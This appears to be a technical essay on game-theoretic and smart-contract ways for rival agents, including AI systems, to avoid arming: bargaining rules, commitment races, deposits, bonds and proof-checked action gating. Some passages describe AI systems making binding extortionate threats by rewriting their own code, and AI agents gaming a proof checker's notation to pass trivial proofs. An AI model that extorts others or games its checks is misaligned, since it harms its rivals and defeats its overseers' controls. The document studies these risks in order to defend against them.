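Skaperdas covers all three settlements with one formula, in which the first agent's share is γp1 + (1 − γ)/2 and γ is the weight the rule puts on winning chances. γ is 1 for division by winning chances, φ for the surplus rule and 0 for the fixed half. In the example, each agent buys 25γ guns and nets 50 − 25γ. γ can also represent uncertainty about the rule. If both agents think there is a 40% chance that a mediator will divide by winning chances and a 60% chance that it will impose equal halves, each buys 10 guns. A contract that fixes the rule in advance can remove that uncertainty.

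These figures depend partly on where the resource comes from. In the guns-versus-butter model, Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that agents arm as heavily for war as they do when output is divided according to their chances of winning, because a war would have destroyed part of the output they give up to make guns. If each agent starts with 50 and half the output would survive a war, each makes 25 guns in both cases. Under the surplus rule, each makes about 17 and ends up with about 33. The three settlements still rank in the same order, with the fixed half best.

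The fixed half also depends on the escrow. If the agents only promise each other an equal split, one of them can secretly buy a gun, refuse the split, fight its unarmed rival and win whatever survives. At φ = 0.5, it wins 50 less the cost of the gun, so it gains nothing by cheating. But if a fight would destroy only a fifth of the resource, it nets 79. A promise to share equally is therefore safe only where fighting would destroy at least half of the resource. A contract that already holds the resource leaves nothing to fight over, as long as nobody can seize the escrowed assets.

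### Bargaining rules and norms against threats

Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, asked which bargaining rules lead to the least arming. In their model, two agents dispute a piece of land, and each also has some secure land of its own. Each agent divides its labour between making guns and working the land. Extra land is worth less the more an agent already has, so both prefer a share of the disputed land to a gamble on all of it. Anbarci and his co-authors compare three rules:

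- **Split the surplus** gives both agents the same gain over their threat points.
- **Equal sacrifice** starts from the best payoff each agent could hope for, which is what it would get if its rival accepted the bare minimum. Both agents then give up the same amount.
- **Kalai–Smorodinsky**, named after two economists, gives each agent the same fraction of the gain it could hope for.

When the agents are identical, each gets half of the disputed land under every rule, so any guns they buy are wasted. They buy the most guns and get the lowest payoffs under the split-the-surplus rule. They buy the fewest and get the highest payoffs under the equal-sacrifice rule, with Kalai–Smorodinsky in between on both. Under split-the-surplus, a gun raises its owner's threat point, which directly increases its share, while both agents bear the loss of output. Under equal-sacrifice, a gun helps its owner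 only indirectly, by lowering the best payoff its rival could hope for.

If the agents differ a great deal in what they own or how well they produce, there may be no rule that is best for both. In numerical trials, Anbarci and colleagues found that the differences had to be substantial before equal sacrifice stopped being best for both agents, and that the other two rules never were. A later paper, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, adds trade between the rivals. If the gains from trade are large enough, either equal sacrifice or split the surplus can support peace without any arms, but the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, always leads to some arming.

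When two agents divide a sum of money, these rules all give the same result as the surplus rule, 12.5 guns each, because whatever one agent gives up, the other gains in full. Reducing arms further requires a rule that puts less weight on the threat point than these do.

Anbarci and colleagues interpret such rules as norms against threats, and suggest that diplomats who complain about threats may help sustain those norms. It is doubtful that a norm that keeps arms low would emerge on its own. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, studies which norms are easiest to sustain when agents can impose some other outcome at a cost to themselves. The answer is the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an equal split of the money or something else, depending on the technology Tatur assumes. Agents that write their rule into a contract don't have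 to wait for a norm to emerge, but they do have to agree on the rule early enough.

### Arming before signature

A permanent ban on arming can lead to a burst of arming before the agents sign it. Suppose the resource yields 100 in each of T periods, guns last for one period, and the agents value later periods as much as the present one. They plan to sign a single contract that forbids arms from then on and divides all T periods' output by the surplus rule, using the arms each agent holds at signing.

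Under a pact lasting T periods, the agents bargain over 100T instead of 100, so the formula G = φV/4 gives 12.5T guns each. Before a ten-period pact, each agent buys 125 guns. It then receives 500 over the ten periods and nets 375. With a separate deal in each period, each agent would buy 12.5 guns ten times, for the same total and the same net. The pact prevents all arming after it is signed, but it doesn't reduce the total number of guns bought.

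This comparison assumes that a fight would decide only the period in which it took place. Skaperdas studies the case where the winner keeps the resource for good. Each separate deal is then made under the threat of a war over everything that remains, which makes guns more valuable in the early periods. With two periods, each agent buys 25 guns in the first and 12.5 in the second, whereas a single pact would need only the first 25.

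A long future can even make separate short deals impossible. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that over two periods, if later income counts as much as present income and m = 1, agents prefer war to short deals once more than 80% of the resource would survive the fighting. At φ = 0.5, agents likewise choose war once six periods remain, because fighting once wastes less than staying armed throughout. War over six periods nets each agent 75, while a permanent pact nets each 225, even after each has bought 75 guns to improve its terms. A permanent pact can therefore be well worth signing under the surplus rule, although whatever the agents spend on guns beforehand is still wasted.

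The waste disappears if the agents' shares do not depend on the arms they hold at signing. A contract can fix the shares at half each, or base them on something guns cannot change, such as what each agent contributed to the resource. It could also base them on the arms each agent held on a date before either expected a pact, so that later purchases do not affect the shares. A rule that puts less weight on arms reduces the waste in proportion. With γ = 0.2, for example, each agent buys 5T guns.

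An agreement on fixed shares fails if the better-armed agent can refuse to sign it. With 30 guns against 10, an agent gets 62.5 of a prize of 100 under the surplus rule and 50 under a fixed equal split, so it will hold out for the surplus rule. An agent that foresees this has a reason to arm before they negotiate the rule. The agents therefore need to be bound to fixed shares before either has arms to bargain with, perhaps from the moment their owners deploy them.

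### Making threats credible

An agent that can bind itself early can also use that commitment to claim more than half of the resource. Binding rules can support very unequal divisions as well as equal ones, and nothing in the theory of commitment favours an equal split. Which division the agents reach may depend on who commits first.

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a smart contract as a device that removes some of its owner's future moves. By removing its option to show mercy, for example, an agent can make an otherwise empty threat credible. If only one agent can deploy a contract, the model reduces to Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model, in which a dominant firm commits to a strategy and a rival then responds. If both agents can deploy contracts, the one that goes first can make its moves depend on the other's contract. Going first is never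 a disadvantage, because an agent can always deploy a contract that commits it to nothing.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) give a simple example in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*. One agent can keep a coin or hand it to a second agent, which can then trigger a nuclear explosion that destroys them both. Without contracts, the first agent keeps the coin, because the second would not destroy itself over a coin. If the second agent can deploy a contract that triggers the explosion unless it receives the coin, the first agent hands the coin over.

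In the arming contest, as noted earlier, a contract that only fixes the number of its owner's guns does not help the owner. But suppose a fight would leave a prize worth 50, both agents can deploy contracts, and A goes first. A deploys a contract that commits it to fight with g guns unless B deploys one that keeps B unarmed and accepts a small share of the prize. If B refuses, its best reply is to hold √(50g) − g guns. The table shows what each agent gets for different values of g. The last column gives the most A can demand before B would rather fight.

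| Arms A threatens to use | B nets by resisting | A nets if B resists | Limit of what A can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| 18 | 8 | 12 | 92 |
| 32 | 2 | 8 | 98 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If B resists, a more extreme threat is worse for A to carry out, but it also leaves B with less. Since B gives in, A never has to build the guns. A can make this demand only because B can bind itself, the same ability B needs for an agreement to disarm.

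One possible reply is to accept only safe reaction functions, meaning binding rules that never leave their owner with less than it could guarantee itself. This rules out some reckless threats, but it doesn't protect the victim, because a safe rule can still back a large demand. Suppose A's rule is to meet g guns with 50 − g guns, or with none if g is above 50. Whenever B arms with up to 50 guns, the two sides together spend 50 to fight over 50, and each expects to win back what it spent, for a net of zero. The rule is safe because zero is all that A could guarantee itself, yet B would be better off accepting a share of 1.

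The conditional disarmament rule from earlier, under which B arms only if its rival does, protects B better. An armed rival nets at most 12.5 against this rule, the same as in an ordinary war. But A has to know that B is already bound by the rule. If A has already committed to its threat, the rule leads B into a fight.

### Contracts that benefit only their owner

Landis and Schwartzbach define a Stackelberg attack as an agent's use of a commitment to change the outcome so that it benefits or another agent is worse off. A game is Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium outcomes stay the same when agents can make such commitments, whatever the order. Landis and Schwartzbach test two published escrow contracts for the sale of goods and find that only one is resilient.

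The vulnerable contract, by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, is for selling digital goods. The seller publishes a fingerprint of the file, both parties pay a deposit into the contract, and the buyer also pays in the price. After receiving the file, the buyer either accepts it or disputes it. In a dispute, the contract compares the file with the fingerprint, and a buyer who complained falsely loses the deposit. The attack uses this penalty against an honest buyer. Before the sale, the seller commits to sending a wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one, and so to losing the deposit.

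Suppose the file is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and the deposit is 20. An honest sale would net the buyer 40. If the buyer gives in to the threat, it receives the file but loses the deposit, and nets 20. If it refuses, it nets nothing, so it gives in. The seller earns no more than in an honest sale, and Landis and Schwartzbach assume that it is malicious enough to harm the buyer when it loses nothing by it. This makes the attack a weaker case than the extortion in the arming contest, but it shows that an attacker can use a deposit meant to keep people honest to punish them for being honest.

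Schwartzbach's resilient contract refers disputes to an oracle, a source that reports facts from outside the ledger to a smart contract. The oracle is sometimes wrong, so a seller that forces a false dispute may lose its own deposit. The seller then has no reason to force one, and its threat is too weak to make the buyer comply.

Testing an arms agreement for such attacks may be difficult. Landis and Schwartzbach give an efficient method for two agents that move in turn and see each other's moves. It does not cover agents that choose their arms at the same time. With three or more agents, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. The test would also need to let both sides commit, because both escrow contracts pass when only one side can, and the vulnerable one fails only when both can.

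A third agent can sometimes protect the victim. In another of Landis and Schwartzbach's examples, an ally commits to a move that makes the attacker's threat backfire, so the attacker drops it. The ally has to commit before the attacker does, and Landis and Schwartzbach prove that an extra agent that commits last cannot undo an attack that already works.

Commitments can also help several agents at the expense of an outsider. Landis and Schwartzbach cite their earlier work on blockchain fees, in which users bind themselves so that they pay the operator less, which benefits everyone except the operator. Two agents dividing a resource could use commitments in the same way against a third claimant.

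### Races to commit

If the first agent to commit gets the better terms, both agents have reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, calls agents that choose entirely by expected consequences both bullies and cowards. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in, and it gives in to credible threats itself. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

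An agent commits first, in this sense, if it does so before learning of its rival's commitment, even if the rival committed earlier. An agent may therefore want to bind itself before it has found out much about its rival or thought through the consequences. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and end up at war. This could not happen over a sum of money, which both solutions divide the same way, but it could over land or computing power that the two systems value differently.

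Kokotajlo argues that even a capable agent might not foresee the disaster and choose a better commitment, because the pressure to be early makes agents commit before they are wise enough to choose well. To the objection that people seldom carry out ruinous threats, he answers that an AI can make a threat binding by changing its own code, and that it may care less about its reputation. He ends by saying that he isn't certain this is a big problem. His argument is strongest for agents that meet once with a great deal at stake, and much weaker for agents that must deal with many others who remember how they behaved.

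An agent could try to stay out of the race by refusing to look at its rival's commitments until it has made its own, since a threat it hasn't read can't influence it. The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) initially relied on a version of this idea, but in April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. A more basic difficulty for an arms agreement is that conditional disarmament requires each agent to respond to the other's commitments.

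Simultaneous commitment still allows conditional rules, but prevents either agent from gaining an advantage by committing first. Each agent sends its rule to a coordinating contract in sealed form, and the contract opens both at once, so neither agent can base its rule on having seen the other's. However, anyone can deploy a contract on an open blockchain without permission, as Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach point out, so an agent could publish a threat elsewhere before the sealed exchange begins.

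The agents could also require multilateral consent, so that no contract takes effect until everyone it concerns has signed. An agent that demands 98 then gets nothing if its rival refuses. But this works only if refusing is harmless. An agent that has bound itself elsewhere to attack anyone who refuses can still extort a signature. Both safeguards therefore depend on the agents being unable to make binding threats outside the shared contract.

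### When demands clash

Even agents that commit at the same moment can lock in demands that do not fit together. In an example from *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which Anthony DiGiovanni published in 2026, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each can verify the other's policy only after a delay, so both may have locked in their demands before either finds out. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation.)

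Suppose the prize is 100, φ = 0.5, and each agent either locks in a demand for 60 or stays flexible. If both stay flexible, they get 50 each. If only one locks in, it gets 60 and the other accepts 40. If both lock in, they fight and net 12.5 each. Each agent therefore does better by choosing the opposite of what its rival chooses.

If neither can tell what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each locks in with some probability q. At that probability, the two choices must be equally good. Writing c for what each agent nets after a clash, the condition is

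60(1 − q) + cq = 50(1 − q) + 40q

which gives q = 10/(50 − c). With c at 12.5, each agent locks in about 27% of the time, and they fight about 7% of the time. Greedier demands are more dangerous. If the locked demand is 75 instead of 60, each agent locks in two-thirds of the time, and they fight in 44% of cases.

Two agents could agree in advance that if their demands clash, they will draw lots for the undamaged resource instead of fighting over it. Researchers study such fallback rules as safe Pareto improvements, which DiGiovanni describes as changes to the agents' bargaining strategies that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. The agents would not need to agree on what is fair, and neither would give up bargaining power.

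A less harsh fallback rule can also encourage agents to take more risks. The table applies the formula for q to several fallback rules, assuming that the agents adjust their behaviour to each rule.

| Each nets after a clash | Chance that each agent locks in 60 | Chance of a clash | Each nets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 (war) | 27% | 7% | 47.3 |
| 25 (lots weighted by winning chances) | 40% | 16% | 46 |
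| 40 | 100% | 100% | 40 |
| 50 (equal halves, no arms) | 100% | 100% | 50 |

A fallback that gives an agent 25 or 40 after a clash leaves both agents slightly worse off than the threat of war, because they clash much more often. A fallback of equal halves without arms solves this problem, since the agents then lose nothing by clashing. But an agent that hopes to win the race for 60 may refuse to sign such a rule. A safe Pareto improvement is meant to avoid this trouble by leaving the agents' demands unchanged, but that is easier to define than to enforce. DiGiovanni accepts that agents may not adopt such improvements, because earlier commitments rule them out or because the agents have undermined the other side's incentive to agree.

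A related approach is to give an agent a surrogate goal. The agent is made to care about something its owner would not mind losing, in the hope that extortionists will threaten that instead. They may still get what they want, but if a threat fails and they carry it out, it does the owner little harm. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld first proposed this in 2016.

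Even finding out whether a safe improvement is available can be hard. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can verify only afterwards. They find efficient methods for some cases and find that others are computationally hard.

Programs that can renegotiate do not have to agree on a particular improvement in advance. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proves that, under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least down to the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. Renegotiation guarantees nothing above this floor. If the only possible splits are 60–40, 50–50 and 40–60, each agent is sure of 40. But if the agents can divide the prize in any way, giving everything to one of them is also efficient, so the floor is zero.

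## Enforcement by forfeited deposits and by checks before each action

An agreement to disarm needs enforcement, which can either take money from an agent that arms or stop it from buying the gun. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly divides safeguards for AI agents that deal with each other across organisations into prevention and recovery. It lists smart contracts under prevention, and puts arbitration and cancellation periods under recovery, with the warning that these two work only at human speed. A smart contract that holds a deposit doesn't fit neatly under prevention, because the agent can still buy the gun, and whether it wants to depends on how likely it is to lose the deposit.

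The timing matters because some of an agent's actions can't be reversed. Chan and colleagues suggest that preventing such actions or compensating for them may work better than trying to undo them. An agent that loses the whole prize to a single gun may never get it back. Under anarchy, its compensation has to come from a deposit the cheat made in advance.

### Hostages and bonds

Rulers used this method long before software existed. A king who sent his son to live at a rival's court had more to lose by attacking, and the two rulers needed no judge. Thomas Schelling discussed such exchanges in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and described the nuclear balance of terror as a modern version of them. The economist Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) applied the idea to trade. A supplier that must build equipment useful for only one customer can protect itself by asking that customer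 to put up something valuable, which the customer loses if it cancels its orders.

Williamson also saw that a hostage can tempt whoever holds it. In his example, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the plainer one, because the other court is less likely to find an excuse to keep her. The best hostage is precious to the giver and of little use to the holder. A bond also serves as a hostage, but money is as useful to the holder as to the giver. A smart contract can remove this temptation by destroying forfeited money instead of paying it to the rival, but then honest agents bear the full cost of every mistaken forfeit.

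### The life of a deposit

In an agreement between two agents to hold no arms, a deposit could work as follows:

1. Each agent pays its deposit into a smart contract that states which arms it forbids, how long the ban lasts and how the agents will settle disputes. If only one deposit arrives, the contract returns it and the ban never starts.
2. While the ban lasts, the rival or an oracle can report a violation.
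3. The accused agent has a fixed period in which to contest the report.
4. If it doesn't contest the report, or contests it and loses, it forfeits its deposit.
5. An agent with no upheld report against it gets its deposit back at the end.

The deposit here is a penalty, whereas in Gudmundsson and Hougaard's design it was a budget that capped what an agent's rule could spend.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype of a similar system, called Recourse, which pays for damage that AI agents do by mistake, such as deleting too much of a customer's database. The company running the agent locks up money as a bond. Recourse lets the agent act only if the bond covers the largest payout the action could trigger, on top of any claims still open. If something goes wrong, software first tries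 to repair the damage, for example by restoring a backup. A formula agreed in advance then calculates the payout from signed records of what the agent did and what the repair failed to fix.

The person claiming the payout posts a bond of their own. For a set period, anyone who thinks the claim is false can post a bond against it. If nobody does, the contract pays, even if the company refuses to cooperate. Claims that the records cannot settle go to arbitration.

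In tests on a simulated database, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local repair alone. An ordinary escrow service run by a single company did equally well, because it used the same payout formula. Using a blockchain instead prevented any single company from keeping the money, refusing to pay or blocking a dispute. This protection could matter a good deal to rivals who have no third party they all trust, though it adds little for parties who already trust the same company.

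Recourse is not designed for the kind of harm that arming causes. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude stolen data, irreversible transfers and physical damage, because the parties cannot set a reliable upper limit on such losses in advance. Recourse is also meant to compensate, and compensation deters cheating only if nearly every violation is detected. If an agent gains 50 by cheating and has to repay 50 half of the time, it still gains 25 on average, so a deposit meant to deter cheating has to be larger than the gain from cheating.

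### How large the deposit has to be

In the running example, where the prize is 100, cheating on an unarmed rival raises an agent's net payoff by about 50, from 50 to almost 100.

Let q be the probability that a cheat forfeits its deposit, f the probability that an honest agent forfeits its deposit because of a false report, and D the size of the deposit. Suppose for now that the contract destroys forfeited money. An honest agent expects to net 50 − fD, and a cheat expects to net about 100 − qD. Honesty is at least as profitable if

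D ≥ 50/(q − f)

With perfect detection and no false reports, a deposit of 50 is enough. If the chance of catching a cheater is q = 0.5 and the chance of falsely reporting an honest agent is f = 0.1, each agent must deposit 125, which is more than the whole prize. With q = 0.3 and f = 0.2, each must deposit 500. If q and f are equal, no deposit works, because an agent is as likely to lose its deposit by staying honest as by cheating. Both q and f depend on what anyone can observe about an agent's arms.

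A deposit of 125 excludes any agent that cannot raise 125, however honest it is. It is also expensive for honest agents, which lose 12.5 on average to false reports and so net 37.5. That is still better than the 25 they would get by arming. In general, signing beats arming as long as fD is no more than 25, and at the smallest deposit that deters cheating, this means

q ≥ 3f

If honest agents face a 10% risk of a false report, the contract must therefore detect at least 30% of cheats. At exactly 30%, the deposit would be 250, and losses from false reports would cancel out everything the agents gained by disarming.

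The agents also lose whatever they could have earned with the money while it is locked up. With q = 0.5 and f = 0.1, arming becomes the better choice if this loss exceeds 12.5, or 10% of the deposit.

### Keeping a few guns

The agents can manage with much smaller deposits if they don't disarm completely. Suppose each promises to hold g guns, so that each nets 50 − g if both comply. As the formula for the conditional disarmament rule showed, an agent that responds to g guns in the most profitable way nets (10 − √g)². The gain from cheating is the difference between the two:

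(10 − √g)² − (50 − g) = 2(5 − √g)²

The agents need a deposit equal to this gain divided by q − f. The table is for q = 0.5 and f = 0.1, again on the assumption that the contract destroys forfeited money.

| Arms each agent promises | Gain from cheating | Deposit needed | Each nets after false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 125 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 32 | 80 | 41 |
| 3 | 21.4 | 53 | 41.7 |
| 4 | 18 | 45 | 41.5 |
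| 16 | 2 | 5 | 33.5 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The agents do best with about three guns each. This requires less than half the deposit that complete disarmament would, and the agents save more on false reports than the guns cost. Without false reports, complete disarmament would be best for any agents that could afford the deposit. The comparison assumes that q and f are the same in every row. In practice, an inspector may find it harder to tell 3 guns from 13 than to detect any guns at all, which would favour a complete ban.

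### Who gets the forfeited money

If the contract pays forfeited deposits to the rival instead of destroying them, the gains and losses from false reports cancel out on average. With complete disarmament and deposits of 125, each honest agent loses an average of 12.5 to false reports against itself and receives 12.5 from false reports against its rival, so it nets 50. The payments also compensate the victim of a real violation. An honest agent that loses the prize to a cheating rival collects 62.5 on average and loses 12.5 to false reports, leaving it with the same 50 as in peace.

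But each agent now has a reason to make false reports. Every percentage point it adds to its rival's risk of a wrongful forfeit is worth 1.25 to it. More false reports also require larger deposits, which make each false report more profitable. If f rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the deposit has to double to 250. Chan and colleagues expect AI agents to get better at writing convincing false reports, and suggest that linking reports to an identified person or company might help.

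In the worst case, a dispute over the deposits replaces the arms race. Suppose each agent accuses the other, and their spending on evidence and argument decides the case the way guns decide the original contest. The loser pays its deposit of 125 to the winner, so winning is 250 better than losing. By the formula G = mV/4 with m = 1, each agent spends 62.5 on the case. Each agent then nets 50 − 62.5 = −12.5, compared with 25 in the arms race.

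Bonds can discourage false reports. In Recourse, someone who makes a false claim loses a bond if a challenger proves them wrong, and a challenger who turns out to be mistaken also loses a bond. Let γ be the size of the challenger's bond relative to the claimant's, and c the cost of checking the claim as a fraction of the claimant's bond. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, a challenge is worth making if the challenger's chance of winning is above

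(γ + c)/(1 + γ)

If the bonds are equal and checking costs almost nothing, the challenger needs to be more than 50% sure. If its bond is only a quarter of the claimant's, 20% is enough. Cheaper challenges also make it easier to harass honest claimants, and Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the balance to the parties.

If nobody checks a claim, Recourse pays it whether or not it is true. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that small or obscure contracts will remain exposed to false claims until someone pays people to watch them. This should be less of a problem between two agents with 125 each at stake, since the accused agent has a strong reason to check. Ambiguous evidence is more worrying, because the outcome may then depend on which agent argues better.

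### Early warning

So far, the victim has learned of the violation too late to do anything about it. Suppose instead that it learns in time to arm, so that both agents end up with 25 guns and net 25 each. A cheat then nets 25 if the other side notices and almost 100 if it doesn't. On average, that is

25q + 100(1 − q)

which is no more than 50 once q reaches 2/3. Beyond that point, the agents don't need a deposit at all.

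A false alarm now ends the peace for both agents. If each agent has an independent 10% chance of causing one, peace lasts 81% of the time, and each honest agent nets about 45. The required detection rate rises from 67% to 70%.

Early warning also helps when detection is too weak to deter cheating by itself, because it lowers the deposit needed. Suppose a cheat is caught with probability q = 0.5 and an honest agent is falsely reported with probability f = 0.1. Before any forfeit, a cheat expects a payoff of about 59 and an honest agent about 45. A deposit of 34 is enough to remove the advantage of cheating, compared with 125 if the victim has no time to react. Honest agents net about 42 after deposits lost to false reports.

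The warning has to go out before the accused agent has had its full period to contest the report. A sensible contract would therefore alert the rival immediately and decide later who loses a deposit. This order is reasonable because, under the earlier terms, an honest agent would lose 25 from a false alarm but 125 from a wrongful forfeit.

Early warning works only if the rival can arm before the cheater attacks. Software agents might attack within seconds of obtaining the means, so the rival may have little time unless the cheater's preparations are slow, such as renting and setting up a large amount of computing power. An agent that keeps money and suppliers ready to arm quickly also hasn't fully disarmed.

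### When the deposit comes back

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could use escrow to make a promise of restraint over powerful AI credible. An escrow payment can in principle be as large as the promise requires. But if the United States gets its money back on a fixed date, or when AI reaches a certain stage, it could delay the conflict until then. Politically possible amounts may also be small compared with the value of powerful AI, and a country with such AI might be able to steal the money back.

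Returning a deposit in stages does not weaken deterrence if the gain from cheating shrinks at the same rate. Suppose the resource yields 100 in each of ten periods, one successful attack wins everything that remains, q is 0.5, and there are no false reports. A cheat gains 50 per remaining period, so the deposit has to be 100 per remaining period. The contract can therefore start with a deposit of 1,000 and return 100 after each period.

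However, if AI becomes more powerful, the gain from breaking the promise may grow, and the deposit would have to grow with it. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses leaving resources in escrow indefinitely while the owner keeps access to them for legitimate uses. Whoever controls the escrow might be able to destroy the resources if they noticed a violation. The resources would then be much like a traditional hostage, since the owner would keep benefiting from them only while it kept its promise.

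### Proof-Carrying Contracts

A deposit cannot deter an agent that stands to gain more from arming than it can put up, so such an agent has to lose the ability to arm. Deng and Conitzer call a player's binding commitment not to use certain strategies "disarmament". Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out that such commitments cannot resolve every social dilemma, and that a contract dictating what agents do can be harder to specify and enforce than one that only transfers rewards between them.

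Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a way to enforce limits on what an agent does. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which holds any money, passwords or documents that the contract covers. The agent can affect the outside world only by using tools that the contract provides, such as one for making payments. The contract has clauses, which must hold at every moment, and usually a goal, which triggers a payment when the agent achieves it. Each time the agent wants to use a tool, the following happens:

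1. The agent submits its request together with a mathematical proof that the action will respect the clauses.
2. The Airlock works out for itself what the proof has to show. It uses the clauses, a model of everything the tool might do, and the information that the agent can see.
3. A small program checks the proof.
4. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent receives an error message.

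The proof must cover every situation consistent with what the agent can see. In each situation, every outcome the model allows must satisfy the clauses, including states partway through the action. The model must also allow at least one outcome, because otherwise an agent could "prove" an action safe simply because the model had no outcomes for it.

The Airlock writes the statement itself because an agent might otherwise prove something easier. Ciliberto and colleagues mention a case in which AI agents exploited changes to a proof-checking system's notation. Such changes can turn a difficult statement into a trivial one.

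The approach builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. In Necula's scheme, a program comes with a proof of its safety, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is easy, even when finding it is very hard. The agent has to find the proof, and nobody has to trust the agent, because the Airlock accepts only correct proofs.

Proofs also allow more freedom than fixed rules. In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels for at most 2,000 euros. A limit of 600 euros a night would keep the agent within the budget, but it would also forbid spending 900 euros on the first night and 500 on each of the others. That plan costs 1,900 euros in total, so the agent can prove that each booking stays within the budget.

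Under the same contract, the Airlock holds a 300-euro fee. When the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the family has its visa, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days go by, the family gets the fee back.

### What the guarantee covers

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from the moment the contract starts until it closes, whatever the agent tries to do. The agent may even be malicious, or under the control of someone who has hijacked it. They also checked their proofs by computer, using a system called Lean. The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

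- The checking program accepts only proofs that are correct.
- The models of the tools cover everything that can happen while a tool runs.
- The Airlock's own control routine starts the contract in a state that satisfies the clauses, and keeps it in such a state between the agent's actions.
- The Airlock runs exactly as designed.
- Its records describe the world correctly.
- The clauses really do give the protection that the parties want.
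- The agent has no way to act except through the Airlock.

The method's main attraction is that none of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest. But the parties still have a lot to establish. A proof that the agent spent no more than 2,000 euros is of little use if a hotel charges a fee that the records miss. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the parties record who is responsible for each assumption and what happens if it fails. An agent that finds no proof stays within the clauses but gets nothing done. The researchers leave it to later work to measure whether agents can find proofs in time and whether people can write contracts that capture what they mean.

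Ciliberto and colleagues cover one agent under one contract and leave the case of several agents acting on shared resources to a second paper. Mutual disarmament needs two agents bound at the same time. Each could have its own Airlock and its own limit on arms, but if one contract starts an hour before the other, one agent is bound for that hour while its rival can still arm. If each Airlock waits until the other is ready, both might wait forever, so the agents would probably need a shared contract that starts both limits together. They would have the same problem when the limits end.

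### A clause that limits arming

Suppose the agents have promised to hold no more than 4 guns each, and that a gun still costs 1. The contract could list the tools that count as arming, such as one for buying attack software and one for renting computing power, and cap each agent's total spending on them at 4. Before each purchase, an agent would have to prove that its spending so far plus the highest possible price of the purchase is within the limit. A complete ban is simpler, because the contract can leave those tools out of the set an agent can request.

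Rented computing power needs more care, because it goes on costing money after the agent has ordered it. Ciliberto and colleagues work through a budget for computing that would suit this purpose. Let b be the bill so far, r the highest rate at which running jobs can add to it, and h the longest time needed to shut them down. With a limit of 4, the clause is

b + rh ≤ 4

The term rh is the money reserved to pay for the shutdown. If the agent has spent 2.5, its jobs cost 0.5 an hour and a shutdown can take an hour, spending plus the reserve comes to 3. The Airlock's control routine then checks whether it can safely wait another hour. Waiting and then shutting down would bring the bill to at most 3.5, so it waits.

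Suppose the agent now asks to start another job that costs 0.7 an hour. The total would be 2.5 + 1.2, or 3.7, so the agent can prove that the action is allowed if starting the job takes no more than a quarter of an hour. After that, waiting a full hour could bring the bill to 4.9, so the control routine stops the jobs immediately. If the new job cost 1.2 an hour, the total would be 4.2, so no correct proof would exist and the Airlock would refuse the request.

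Here the agents need no deposit or judge, because the Airlock blocks the spending before it happens. But the clause limits only what the agent does through the Airlock with tools on the list.

### Arms from outside the Airlock

The Airlock confines the agent and every process that runs on its behalf, but not the agent's owner, so it has the same weakness as the binding rules and programs discussed earlier. A company could sign a strict limit for its agent and still buy attack software with its own money. A clause covering everything the company owns would have to assume that the company has no other way to arm, which is what its rival wants to know.

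This gap matters less in the travel example, because the family mainly wants to protect its own money and passport, and the Airlock can hold both. In the arming contest, the danger comes from things the Airlock doesn't hold, so it may be better to have it hold the contested prize than to try to control every possible weapon. If the Airlock can't hold the prize, its checks can still help by making arming take more resources.

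Suppose that guns bought outside the Airlock cost k times as much as guns bought through it. When each agent holds the promised g guns, one more gun adds about 25/g to its expected winnings, by the condition for the best level of arms in the basic contest. Neither agent wants to buy an extra gun outside if k is at least 25/g. If outside guns cost twice as much, the agents can keep a promise of 12.5 guns each without any deposit, and each nets 37.5. If outside guns cost five times as much, they can keep a promise of 5 guns each, and each nets 45. No price is high enough to support complete disarmament, because the first gun against an unarmed rival wins everything.

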